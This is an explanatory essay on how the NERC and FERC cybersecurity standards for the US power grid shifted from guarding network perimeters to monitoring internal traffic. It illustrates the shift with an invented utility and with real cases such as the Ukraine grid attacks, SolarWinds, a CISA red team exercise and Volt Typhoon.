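# From electronic security perimeters to internal network monitoring in the cybersecurity rules for the US power grid

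## How cybersecurity rules for the US grid are made and enforced

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the mandatory security rules for the computers that run the high-voltage power grid in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit company, drafts and enforces them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, approves them and can order new ones. According to FERC, it approved the first set in January 2008 and ordered significant changes at the same time.

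Those first rules concentrated on guarding the border of a utility's control network. FERC did not order a rule on monitoring traffic inside that border until January 2023. It approved the resulting standard, CIP-015-1, in 2025, and utilities must comply from October 2028, more than twenty years after the first rules were approved. A wider version replaces it a year later. The delay also matters to people who write security rules for AI model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model), because they too must decide what to require of a company when an intruder is already inside. Judging the grid's history requires knowing who may write a grid rule, who may only ask for one, and which computers the rule covers.

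### Section 215, step by step

Congress made the grid's reliability rules mandatory in 2005, when it added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section covers the "bulk-power system", which means the interconnected transmission network, its control systems, and the generation needed to keep it reliable. It excludes local distribution lines, Alaska, and Hawaii. The statute explicitly allows reliability standards to address cybersecurity, but they may not require anyone to build new lines or power plants.

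Under the statute, FERC certifies a single organisation to write and enforce the standards, and in July 2006 it certified NERC, a private body. NERC must be independent of the companies it regulates but also give them a fair part in its decisions, so they help write the standards they will have to obey. These standards bind every owner, operator and user of the bulk-power system.

A team of industry experts first drafts a rule and publishes it for comment, and then the industry votes. For the draft to pass, NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) requires that at least 75% of the people and companies who signed up for that ballot respond, and that at least two-thirds of the weighted vote be in favour. The weighted vote excludes abstentions and "no" votes without a written comment.

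NERC weights votes by sorting voters into ten industry segments, working out the share of "yes" votes within each, and averaging the shares. In an example with made-up numbers from NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters are in favour and 116 against. A plain count gives 75% in favour, but the weighted result is 68.6%, barely a pass. One segment in the example has 250 members and another has 20, yet both carry the same weight. Three voters in the small segment could defeat the standard by changing from yes to no, while it would take 38 in the large one.

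Once a ballot passes, NERC's Board of Trustees considers the standard for adoption, and NERC files it with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest", and must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when deciding. If FERC disapproves of the standard, even in part, it must return the standard to NERC for further work.

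Enforcement falls mainly to NERC and to regional bodies such as Texas RE. NERC delegates enforcement to these bodies under agreements that FERC's regulations authorise, and in practice they do most of the checking. Both NERC and the regional bodies audit utilities and can impose penalties, but the utility first gets notice and the chance of a hearing. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, which can uphold, change or cancel it. The penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after the filing. It must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of efforts to fix it. FERC can also penalise a utility directly, without going through NERC.

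### FERC can order a standard but cannot write one

Paragraph (d)(5) of section 215 lets FERC order NERC, on FERC's own initiative or after a complaint, to submit a new or modified standard that addresses "a specific matter". FERC can name a problem, say what a solution must achieve and set a deadline. Section 215 does not let FERC draft the standard itself or correct the wording of one that NERC has filed. A NERC drafting team writes the standard, which then goes through the industry ballot.

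FERC often approves a standard and orders changes to it in the same document, as it did in 2008, so utilities have a usable rule while NERC works on the next version. In March, FERC (2026) approved eleven revised CIP standards but objected to one phrase, which excused a utility from certain duties if the utility itself decided that its equipment could not perform them. The older rules had required utilities to apply for an exception. FERC worried that outside of audits nobody would know how many exceptions utilities had taken. It ordered NERC to set criteria for the exceptions, make utilities report them and send FERC a yearly summary, but let NERC choose whether to do this in the standards, in guidance or in its own rules of procedure.

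NERC's drafters know the equipment, which is an advantage, but the standards they write may be narrower than FERC wanted. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), FERC found that NERC's internal monitoring standard did not fully comply with FERC's 2023 order. FERC approved the standard anyway and gave NERC twelve months to extend it.

This process can move quickly. On 16 July 2026, FERC directed NERC to file standards for data centres and other large computing loads by the end of the year (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The proposal had passed its final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC filed it in November, about four months after the order (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).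 The same steps took seventeen months for internal monitoring.

Each standard comes with an implementation plan that gives utilities time to buy equipment and train staff after FERC approves it. The eleven standards that FERC approved in March 2026 become enforceable in July 2028, according to the schedule for Texas utilities in *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026).

NERC is trying to shorten the drafting and voting stages. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes recommendations that NERC's board accepted in February 2026, including a simpler ballot and a faster path for urgent projects. NERC scheduled a vote on the rule changes for late October. *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* (Curry) reports that a body of around 24 members would replace the large ballot pools, and that some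 utilities fear losing their say and getting more hastily written standards.

### What a standard contains

A NERC standard has several parts, not all of which are binding. The *requirement* states who must do what. The *measure* lists the kinds of evidence that may show the requirement was met. The *violation severity level* grades how far a utility fell short, preferably on a four-step scale. Each requirement also has a *violation risk factor*, which rates how much a violation could affect the grid. The severity level and risk factor help set the starting range for a penalty.

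PRC-029-1, a standard for solar, wind and battery plants that became enforceable in October 2026, makes a good example because it has nothing to do with computer security and is easy to picture:

- **Requirement.** The owner must ensure that each plant can "ride through" a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency, meaning that it keeps running and does not disconnect.
- **Measure.** The owner must have evidence that the plant's design meets this duty, such as simulations or control settings. It must also keep recordings from real disturbances that show the plant did stay on. Coyne quotes both halves.
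- **Violation severity level.** A scale for a duty like this could separate an owner who lacks evidence for one plant from an owner who lacks it for all of them. (The grading here is only an illustration.)

Of these parts, only the requirement and the lines that say whom the standard applies to and when it takes effect are mandatory. NERC includes the rest for information and as guidance on how auditors will judge compliance. A utility cannot violate a measure, and it can offer evidence other than what the measure describes if that evidence shows it met the requirement. The requirement must therefore be worded clearly enough for an auditor to tell from records whether the utility complied.

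### Which computers the rules cover

The CIP standards start from the computer devices whose failure would quickly hurt the grid. Under NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), a device qualifies if disabling or misusing it would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A utility must apply this test as though any backup did not exist. It then groups the qualifying devices into "BES Cyber Systems", each of which performs one or more reliability tasks. BES stands for bulk electric system, NERC's name for roughly the network that section 215 covers.

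The utility rates each of these systems as high, medium or low impact under a standard called CIP-002, based on what the system does and the risk it could pose to the grid. Broadly, high covers systems in large control centres, medium covers those in smaller control centres and at major substations and power plants, and low covers the rest. Because each system is rated separately, one utility may have systems in all three categories.

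FERC estimated in March 2026 that a revised standard for low impact systems would burden 1,673 US entities, but CIP-015-1 does not apply to low impact systems.

For medium impact systems, coverage often depends on a second property, *external routable connectivity*. A system has it if a device outside the system's electronic security perimeter (the logical border around its network) can reach it over a two-way routable connection. "Routable" means that messages carry network addresses, so equipment along the way can pass them from one network to another, as on the internet. An old serial cable between two machines is not a routable connection, because whatever one end sends can go only to the other end.

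The rules give priority to devices with external routable connectivity because a remote attacker has a much harder time reaching devices without it. This is a sensible way to set priorities, though it offers little protection against someone who walks in with an infected laptop. CIP-015-1 covers all high impact systems, but only those medium impact systems that have external routable connectivity.

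### An invented utility

A small example makes the later arguments easier to follow. Larkfield Electric does not exist, and a real utility would have far more equipment. Its control centre has a high impact rating and contains the following machines:

| Machine | Where it sits | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Two operator workstations | Behind the firewall | Show the state of the grid and let operators send commands |
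| Control server | Behind the firewall | Gathers readings from the substations and passes commands to them |
| Data archive | Behind the firewall | Stores past readings and events |
| Engineering laptop | Behind the firewall | Changes settings on the control server and the substation equipment |
| Login server | Outside the firewall | Checks who may connect to the machines inside |
| Badge server | Outside the firewall | Decides which staff cards open which doors |

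The firewall inspects traffic between the control network and everything else and blocks what its rules do not allow. NERC classes the firewall and the login server as "electronic access control or monitoring systems" (EACMS), and the badge server as a "physical access control system" (PACS). Neither server runs the grid, but an intruder who took over the login server could get through the firewall by posing as an authorised employee.

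Two Larkfield substations, both rated medium impact, connect to the control centre. A substation is a site where power lines meet, with transformers to change the voltage and circuit breakers to switch lines on and off. The north substation has its own firewall and a routable link to the control centre, so it has external routable connectivity. The south substation still uses a serial line, so it has no such connectivity. CIP-015-1 would therefore require Larkfield to monitor the networks inside the control centre and the north substation, but not the equipment at the south substation.

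Suppose an operator needs to take a power line out of service so a crew can repair it. The line ends at a circuit breaker in the north substation. The operator finds the breaker on the workstation, selects "open" and confirms. The workstation sends this request to the control server, which checks that the operator's account has permission to operate that breaker. The server then writes a short command addressed to the substation's controller, a small rugged computer wired to the equipment there.

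The command leaves the control centre through the firewall, crosses Larkfield's communication link and passes through the firewall at the substation. The controller reads the command and switches on a current in a small coil inside the breaker. The coil releases a latch, a spring pulls the breaker's metal contacts apart, and power stops flowing through the line. A sensor detects the new position and the controller reports it to the control server, which updates the operator's screen and sends a copy to the data archive. The whole process takes a few seconds at most.

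Larkfield's controller acts on any correctly written command from the control server and cannot check whether an operator asked for it. The message from the server to the substation passes through the control centre's firewall, but the earlier message from the workstation to the server does not.

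## The electronic security perimeter

The firewall around Larkfield's control network is part of what the CIP standards call an *electronic security perimeter*. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023) quotes NERC's glossary, which defines this as "the logical border surrounding a network" to which BES Cyber Systems connect through a routable protocol. "Logical" means the border follows network connections rather than walls, so two machines in the same room can be on opposite sides of it. The rules treat the locked room separately, as a "physical security perimeter".

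Traffic enters and leaves through *electronic access points*, which are interfaces on the border, usually on a firewall.

### Larkfield's two perimeters

The perimeter at Larkfield's control centre contains the two operator workstations, the control server, the data archive and the engineering laptop. The archive might not count as a BES Cyber System, because operators can run the grid for a while without past readings. But it shares a network with the control server, so an intruder could use the archive to reach the server. The third version of the CIP standards, which opens with NERC's *Cyber Security — Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009), already required utilities to protect less important machines inside the perimeter along with the critical ones.

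The login server and the badge server are outside the perimeter, though the rules apply many of the same protections to them.

The north substation has its own perimeter, which contains the controller. The communication link between the two sites is part of neither perimeter. NERC's 2009 text exempted such links and the equipment that carries them, but counted the end points within each perimeter as access points. The south substation has no perimeter because its serial line is not routable.

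A workstation's request to the control server stays inside the first perimeter. Network engineers call such communication between devices within a network *east-west traffic*.

### The rule FERC approved in 2008

For many years, utilities ran their control systems with no link to outside computer networks. By the time of FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007), the proposal that led to the first CIP rules, they had increasingly connected these systems to their office networks and to outside networks. They therefore needed a border between the control systems and these other networks.

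FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), also known as Order No. 706, approved eight standards. One of them, CIP-005-1, covered the perimeter and gave each utility four main duties:

- **Identify the border.** The utility had to put every critical device inside a perimeter and identify all the access points.
- **Control access.** It had to control electronic access at every access point. Where technically feasible, it had to use "strong" controls to verify the identity of anyone connecting from outside.
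- **Keep logs.** It had to log access at the access points around the clock, with automatic alerts for unauthorised attempts. Where alerts were not feasible, someone had to review the logs at least every 90 days.
- **Look for weaknesses.** It had to assess the vulnerability of the access points at least once a year.

Under the 2009 version of the standard, a firewall had to block everything the utility had not explicitly allowed, and the utility could allow only the services it needed for operations and monitoring. In a yearly assessment, the utility had to search for unrecorded access points and check for default accounts and passwords. These requirements applied at the perimeter, while another standard, CIP-007, covered the security of the machines inside it.

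### What FERC asked NERC to strengthen

FERC's staff were already thinking about intruders who got past the border. In December 2006 they called the perimeter the appropriate first line of defence, but wanted utilities also to detect and stop intrusions that "penetrate the outer shell", as FERC recounted in 2007. FERC then proposed several changes to CIP-005-1, and settled on these in 2008:

| Subject | CIP-005-1 | FERC's proposal in 2007 | FERC's decision in 2008 |
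|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive measures | A perimeter with controlled access points | Two or more distinct measures | Two or more, with exceptions where this is not technically feasible |
| Identity checks | "Strong" controls | Examples of technology that would qualify | Examples, but equivalent methods also count |
| Review of logs without alerts | At least every 90 days | At least weekly where logs are easy to reach | More often than every 90 days, with NERC to set the interval |
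| Assessment of access points | Yearly, live or on paper | Live every three years, on paper in between | An active test of a representative system every three years, on paper in between |

Most of the industry opposed the first change. NERC took it to mean a second firewall from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one would not expose the network. It accepted this for control centres but questioned the benefit at substations and power plants. Each extra device would delay messages, take up space, need maintenance and add another part that could fail. For example, if two firewalls in series each independently work 99.9% of the time, both work at once only about 99.8% of the time.

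FERC replied that a utility can often set up a defensive device so that traffic still flows when the device fails. (The failed device then protects nothing until someone repairs it, which is easier to accept if there is a second one.) Manitoba, a Canadian commenter, argued that a single electronic measure with an alarm was enough when combined with physical security. FERC disagreed, because a single device is too easy to bypass and a locked door cannot stop an electronic attack. Supporters of the proposal included Juniper, which sells network equipment and so had a commercial interest, and the ISA99 Team, which argued for dividing control networks into smaller isolated parts.

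FERC let NERC decide what the second measure should be and whether it had to be as good as the first. This flexibility answered the complaint that one design would not suit every site. But it also meant that a rule prompted partly by intruders inside the perimeter could end up only strengthening the perimeter. A second firewall helps if the first has a flaw, but someone using an authorised employee's account may pass through both.

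The dispute over identity checks was about the word "strong". FERC thought it gave utilities too little guidance, and offered digital certificates and two-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device) as examples. Entergy, a utility, thought good passwords should be enough if the equipment dropped the connection after three wrong attempts. An auditor would have had trouble judging from the word "strong" alone whether Entergy was right.

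#### How often to read the logs

ReliabilityFirst and SPP, two regional bodies, objected to FERC's proposal for weekly log reviews, pointing out that firewalls at a control centre may record several million events a day. At one entry per second, reading three million of them would take a person more than a month without a break. ISO-NE, which runs New England's grid, had tested similar equipment and concluded that routine manual review would be futile. Other commenters suggested intervals of 30 days, 45 days or a quarter, while Juniper wanted daily reviews with software to pick out the important events.

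FERC agreed that utilities should not have to read every log entry and allowed them to review samples or filtered logs. But it insisted on some human review even where automatic alerts existed, because alerts can miss an unfamiliar attack or a badly configured firewall. It also called a 90-day gap between reviews unacceptable, because an attacker could have reached a critical system in that time and "extended that access throughout the enterprise" without the utility knowing (paragraph 526 of the order).

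This clearly describes an intruder moving around inside a network, fifteen years before FERC ordered utilities to monitor for one. The remedy, however, was to read the border's logs more often. Suppose an intruder enters Larkfield's control network with a stolen password. The access log shows one ordinary login and doesn't record what the intruder then does between the workstation and the control server. A weekly review could help Larkfield notice the login sooner, but only if something about it looks odd.

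#### Whether to test the real system

A paper assessment examines records and settings. In a live assessment, the utility typically uses special software or hardware to scan each access point and see which communications the point actually lets through. FERC wanted a live assessment every three years, but NERC warned that a badly run test, or one that triggered an unknown weakness, could disrupt the grid. FERC answered that unknown weaknesses were one reason to test, since a utility cannot protect itself against a flaw it does not know about.

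FERC nevertheless accepted NERC's compromise, an "active" test on a copy of the system. The copy need not be exact, but the utility has to document how it differs from the real system and how the differences might affect the results. FERC also dropped its demand for a new assessment after every change to the perimeter. Northern California, another commenter, had argued that the demand would encourage utilities with "good enough" security to put off improvements. Under the final decision, a utility would have to test again after replacing a firewall but not after updating the firewall's list of known attacks.

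NERC took years to write these decisions into the standard. By the third version, which its board approved in December 2009, NERC had removed some other language that FERC disliked, including a clause about "reasonable business judgment". But CIP-005 still had the word "strong", the 90-day interval and a yearly assessment with no mention of live or active testing. FERC approved a slightly amended edition in February 2011 that kept all three.

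### Version 5 and the monitoring it required

Under the early standards, each utility used its own risk assessment to decide which assets were critical. A utility that concluded it had none did not have to follow the perimeter standard. Version 5, which FERC approved in 2013 in Order No. 791, replaced these assessments with the high, medium and low impact ratings. Every BES Cyber System was now rated at least low impact, which FERC considered more comprehensive than the earlier approach. But FERC did not require NERC to write specific controls for low impact systems, and utilities still do not have to identify a perimeter around them.

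The definition of the perimeter also changed. The 2008 glossary described a border around a network of "Critical Cyber Assets" with controlled access. The current definition refers to BES Cyber Systems and includes the routable protocol.

By the time FERC reviewed the rules in 2023, two requirements dealt with detecting malicious activity. The one covering network traffic, Requirement R1.5 of CIP-005-6, made utilities monitor for malicious communications at the access points of high and medium impact systems in control centres. This gave control centres a second measure at the border in addition to the firewall's access rules, of the kind FERC had asked for in 2008. At Larkfield, the requirement applied to the control centre's firewall but not to the north substation's, even though that substation has a medium impact rating and a routable link.

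The other requirement, R4 of CIP-007-6, applied to individual devices. A utility had to detect malicious code on its high and medium impact systems, on the other machines inside their perimeters, and on the servers that control electronic and physical access. Antivirus software is a familiar tool for this. FERC noted that the requirement did not oblige utilities to use tools that examine traffic inside the network, such as intrusion detection systems.

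CIP-010 added a check of each device's configuration against a *baseline*, a record of how the device should be set up, including what software it should run. This check can reveal a program that nobody approved, but not an unusual message sent by an approved program.

Suppose an intruder takes over one of Larkfield's workstations and uses the ordinary control software to open a breaker. The workstation's request to the control server stays inside the perimeter, so the monitoring under R1.5 does not cover it. The intruder has installed nothing, so there may be no malicious code to find and no change from the baseline. The control server's command to the substation does cross the perimeter, but it looks the same as one an operator requested.

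The CIP revisions that FERC approved in March 2026 include new definitions of the perimeter and the access point, mainly to accommodate *virtualization*, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. The perimeter will soon be harder to draw because two virtual machines can share a server, and there may be no cable or separate firewall between them. According to *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the revised CIP-005 recognises logical boundaries and "policy enforcement points", which are places, possibly in software, where a system allows or refuses a connection. NERC also changed the language to allow for security models that do not depend on a perimeter, and it broadened change management beyond baselines because virtual machines change so often. Utilities do not have to adopt any of this technology.

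### The case for guarding the border

A perimeter concentrates the work of defence in a few places. Larkfield has five machines inside its control centre but only one firewall to configure, log and test. An auditor can compare the firewall's settings with the list of services that Larkfield needs. A perimeter also protects equipment that has no defences of its own, such as substation controllers, which would be slow and expensive to replace. FERC noted in 2007 that utilities could often secure older systems more easily by placing protective measures in front of them.

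The California Public Utilities Commission was among those who put great trust in strong perimeters. In comments to FERC before the 2007 proposal, it suggested that a system with digital certificates or two-factor authentication was "virtually impenetrable". This was an overstatement, because an identity check offers no protection against an authorised user or malicious software on that user's computer.

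ITC, a company that owns transmission lines, made a more careful argument when FERC proposed internal monitoring in 2022. It argued that preventing breaches of the perimeter was still the most effective way to improve overall security. ITC used a "hub-and-spoke" design with many small perimeters, each containing a few devices that were often close together and had few connections between them. An intruder who broke into one would find little else to attack. The traffic inside was also light and rarely changed, so in ITC's view monitoring it would bring little benefit for the cost. ITC also worried that monitoring could congest networks and slow operators in an emergency.

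As an alternative, ITC suggested *application whitelisting*, which lets a computer run only approved programs. But it accepted that internal monitoring made sense in control centres, which have more systems with more varied connections.

FERC rejected the argument. Whitelisting controls what runs on a device and does not examine network traffic, so FERC considered it useful alongside monitoring but not a replacement for it. Small perimeters did not solve the problem either, because the rules required no monitoring of the traffic inside them. An intruder inside any perimeter might be able to do whatever an authorised user could, including operate the grid, as attackers had shown in Ukraine. FERC also complained that ITC had not explained why monitoring small networks would bring so little benefit.

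FERC was right that dividing a network limits how far an intruder can go but does not reveal that the intruder is there. Regular traffic may help with detection, since an unusual message stands out more when the same few devices exchange the same few messages all day. But FERC's reply to ITC did not estimate the benefit, and ITC's point about cost is harder to dismiss. A utility with fifty small perimeters may have to collect traffic in fifty places, while a utility with one large network could collect it in far fewer. NAGF, a group representing power plant owners, warned that a costly monitoring rule could discourage utilities from dividing their networks. FERC left that problem to NERC's drafting team.

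### An update, an employee and a serial line

Suppose the manufacturer of Larkfield's control server releases an update to which attackers have secretly added their own code. Larkfield's firewall allows the download because the manufacturer is on its list of approved sources. FERC wrote in its 2023 order that in such a case the server accepts the update as trusted code, and no alarm sounds until something behaves abnormally. The server could then install malicious updates on other devices inside the perimeter.

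The existing rules offered some chances to catch the hidden code. Monitoring at the perimeter might detect it contacting the attackers, and a scanner on the server might detect the code itself. The configuration baseline would probably not help, because Larkfield approved the update and would record the new version as correct.

An authorised employee does not need to breach the perimeter. The CIP standards deal with this risk mainly by checking people before they get access. Under NERC's 2009 rules, a utility had to verify each person's identity, check for criminal convictions in the previous seven years, provide training and keep a list of who could use what. It had to remove access within 24 hours if it dismissed someone for cause, and within seven days when someone stopped needing it for any other reason. FERC had asked in 2008 for immediate removal in both cases. These checks reduce the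 number of people who might cause harm, but they provide little information about what an approved person does after logging in. According to FERC, an employee with administrator rights could collect data, create accounts, delete logs or send data out of the network without anyone detecting it.

The serial line to Larkfield's south substation shows a limit of the definition. Under the 2009 rules, a device counted as a critical cyber asset only if it used a routable protocol to communicate outside the perimeter or within a control centre, or if someone could reach it by dial-up modem. If the south substation's controller had had a modem, Larkfield would have had to draw a perimeter around that single access point. With only the serial line, the substation needed no perimeter, and it still needs none under the current definition.

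FERC noted that even medium impact systems without external routable connectivity remain vulnerable to insiders and compromised suppliers, and that the lack of visibility into serial-connected systems may leave them open to attack. The south substation also depends on the control centre at the other end of the line. An intruder who takes over the control server can send a correctly written command down the serial line, and the controller will open the breaker.

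## Assuming the intruder is already inside

*Assume breach* means designing defences as if an intruder were already inside the network, even if the utility does not believe anyone has broken in. Larkfield's engineers, for example, might suppose that an intruder controls the data archive. Because the archive only has to receive readings from the control server, they could block it from connecting to the workstations, set off an alarm if it tries, and keep spare copies of the control software where it cannot reach them. These measures would work the same way whether the intruder came through the firewall, an infected update or a dishonest employee.

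The approach relies on a delay between the break-in and the harm, and there usually is one. FERC described the typical sequence in its 2023 order: attackers gather information, choose a method and a way to deliver it, take control of systems, and then carry out the attack. A utility that misses the early steps can still interrupt the later ones if it can detect them.

### Defence in depth and zero trust

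*Defence in depth* is one of two other ideas that often appear alongside assume breach. It means using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose the system. The layers can be anywhere, including all at the border. The second defensive measure that FERC wanted in 2008 was defence in depth of this kind.

*Zero trust* means nobody gets access merely because of where they are on the network. The standard description is *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under NIST's model, a system checks the user and the device before granting access to each resource, even if the request comes from inside the network.

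The table applies each idea to an intruder at Larkfield who has stolen an operator's password.

| Idea | What Larkfield might add | Effect on the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | A second firewall from another manufacturer | None, if both firewalls let the operator's account through |
| Zero trust | A check of user and device at the control server | Keeps the intruder out, unless they also control the operator's workstation |
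| Assume breach | A sensor that records traffic between the inside machines | Does not stop the login, but may reveal what follows |

NIST tells designers to assume that an attacker is present, so assuming breach is part of zero trust. But a utility can assume breach without adopting zero trust, by installing sensors and leaving its access rules unchanged, and CIP-015-1 requires little more than this.

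### Early statements of the idea

The Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, began campaigning against reliance on network borders in the early 2000s. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, list pressures of that time, including firewalls that were hard to maintain as traffic grew and interior networks that were vulnerable once someone got in. In its *Commandments*, the Jericho Forum (2007) declared, "De-perimeterization has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". It called for protection fitted to each asset and for devices that could maintain their own security.

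The forum disbanded in 2013 because it considered its job done. In announcing the closure, Dobson and Hietala (2013) pointed to cloud computing and to employees bringing their own devices to work.

The forum's argument was mainly about offices, where people and data had moved outside the border. Larkfield's substation controllers, by contrast, stay in place and cannot check who sent a command, so a rule that every device must protect itself would leave them exposed. The forum was right that a border gives weak protection to what is inside, but a utility still needs one.

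In December 2010, Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. Plunkett headed the NSA division that protects national security information and networks. eWeek called Plunkett's point "old advice", so the idea was already familiar to specialists less than three years after FERC approved the first CIP rules. According to Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised*, the NSA responded with standardised systems, constant auditing and sensors.

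Plunkett also said that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. If that is true, sensors will miss the intruders who matter most, and limiting what those intruders can reach is at least as important as detecting them. NIST's 2020 publication turned the assumption that an intruder is already inside into a design method, zero trust, and in 2022 the White House told federal agencies to adopt it.

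### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors for several hours. The main public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and E-ISAC, NERC's centre for sharing threat information. The intruders had sent employees infected Office documents at least six months earlier, and had spent the time since then stealing passwords and studying the control systems. They then entered the control networks through the companies' own VPNs (encrypted connections for remote staff), which did not require a second proof of identity.

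On the day of the attack, the intruders remotely took over operators' workstations and opened breakers at dozens of substations. They also overwrote the software in the converters that connect serial equipment to the network. The companies could no longer send commands to those substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

Monitoring at the border might have caught an infected office computer contacting the attackers, or a VPN login from an unfamiliar address. It would have had little chance of catching the commands to the breakers, which came from real operators' workstations. Internal monitoring had more chances to detect the attack, because the intruders explored for months, remotely controlled machines that operators normally used in person, and uploaded software to converters that might go years without an upload. The companies apparently did not continuously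 monitor traffic inside their control networks.

A second attack, on 17 December 2016, shut down a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour. Investigators have published less about how these intruders got in. Their malware, which the security company ESET named Industroyer, used the grid's own protocols to send commands to the breakers, so no one had to operate the controls by hand.

Each of those commands was correctly written, so a filter that checked only for malformed messages would have passed them. But the software could run through a range of device addresses and switch each one repeatedly, which no operator does. Monitoring that compared commands with their normal pattern could have detected this. But the breakers would already have been opening by then, and an alarm at that stage mostly helps with recovery, so a warning would have had to come earlier to help keep them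 closed.

### SolarWinds

The invented update at Larkfield in the previous section resembles a real case. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. From March 2020, intruders hid code in Orion updates, which SolarWinds signed and sent out as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The intruders then chose a much smaller number of these customers, including US government agencies, to spy on further. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, revealed the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected updates went out.

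The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. The network border failed to keep the code out, but a customer could have seen the server contacting an unfamiliar internet address there. A firewall that let the Orion server reach only approved addresses would have prevented it from receiving the intruders' instructions.

The intruders were unusually hard to detect inside the network because they were using a network management server. Such a server's job is to contact many other machines, often with high privileges, so that activity would have looked normal to a sensor. A change in pattern might have stood out, such as the server opening files it had never opened before or an administrator's account appearing on a new machine. FireEye's discovery began in a similar way, when staff investigated an unfamiliar phone registered to an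 employee's account for two-factor login.

Staff from FERC and NERC published a joint paper on the compromise in July 2021, and FERC used the case six months later to argue for internal monitoring. The case was important to that argument because customers had installed the software themselves.

### A staged attack on a willing organisation

In 2022, a large critical infrastructure organisation asked the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to attack it using a *red team*, a group of specialists who imitate real attackers. The team had three months for the exercise. *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023) describes what happened without naming the organisation or its sector.

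The team picked seven employees, exchanged friendly emails with some of them, and then sent an invitation to an online meeting. The invitation linked to a page where clicking a button downloaded the team's software. The trick worked on two of the seven. A second round of emails, aimed at people with administrator rights on a particular server, tricked one more.

That server was badly configured and kept reusable login tickets for everyone who had connected to it. The team used it to steal a ticket belonging to the *domain controller*, the machine that checks logins across a whole Windows network. With that ticket, the team could obtain password data and forge tickets for almost anyone. Internal firewalls did not stop the team from moving between sites, because they had to allow traffic from the servers that distribute software to employees' computers, and the team had taken over those servers.

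Much of this would have been hard to detect by monitoring the network border, because the team encrypted its outgoing messages and disguised some of them as visits to well-known websites. Internal monitoring could have looked for an ordinary computer requesting a copy of the domain controller's password data, which normally only another domain controller would request.

After this quiet phase, the team carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. Nobody reacted when it scanned the network from inside, sent a gigabyte of imitation sensitive data to an outside system, locked several administrators out of their accounts, or gave a new account control of the whole domain. CISA wrote in its summary that the organisation did not detect the team at any point, but its table of results shows that during a mass query of the user directory, the organisation isolated the computer involved and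 sent it for examination.

The exercise covered only one organisation, whose security CISA considered mature, so it doesn't show how often others would fail. But it is a reason not to expect too much from changing where sensors go, because nobody responded when the gigabyte of data crossed the network border, which organisations have monitored for decades.

A request for a second proof of identity hindered the team more than detection or any other obstacle did, and kept it out of one of its two target systems. The team ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other.

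### Volt Typhoon and the problem of normal behaviour

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and their partners warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* concludes with high confidence that the group wanted to be in position to disrupt physical equipment during a crisis. The group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. China denies this kind of hacking, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*.

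The group usually enters through a flaw in an internet-facing firewall, router or VPN device. It then steals an administrator's password and connects as an employee would. Inside, it mostly avoids malicious software and uses tools that come with Windows, which is known as *living off the land*. In some cases it may have avoided logging in outside working hours so that its logins would not look unusual. It also deletes selected log entries.

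At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving from a file server to the domain controller and then to a server next to the control systems. That server held saved connections that may have given them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another case, they had already reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

A defender can learn very little about such an intruder from a single login with a correct password or one run of a standard Windows tool, but sequences of actions are more informative. The group repeatedly copied the password database from domain controllers, likely from three of them at one victim over four years. It also had to make connections between machines that did not normally communicate. CISA recommended measuring the normal traffic of control systems and raising an alarm for anything outside it, but found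 that many organisations had no such baseline.

If an intruder has been in the network for five years, a baseline of network traffic first recorded this year may include the intruder's connections as normal. Someone therefore has to check what each connection is for when the baseline is first built, in addition to using software that identifies common connections.

CISA advised defenders to assume that the intruders had been inside for a long time. Defenders who found any sign of the group were to assume it had the passwords for the whole domain. This advice puts the "assume breach" principle into practice, but following it is a lot of work because the security team has to reset every account.

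### The utility in Littleton

One Volt Typhoon victim that has spoken publicly is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a utility that serves about 15,000 people in two Massachusetts towns. In November 2023, a caller who claimed to be from the FBI asked the utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, to click on a link. Lawler told Lyons, a reporter for The Register, that he thought it was a scam and hung up. He was convinced only after he called the FBI's Boston office himself and federal officials visited him the following Monday.

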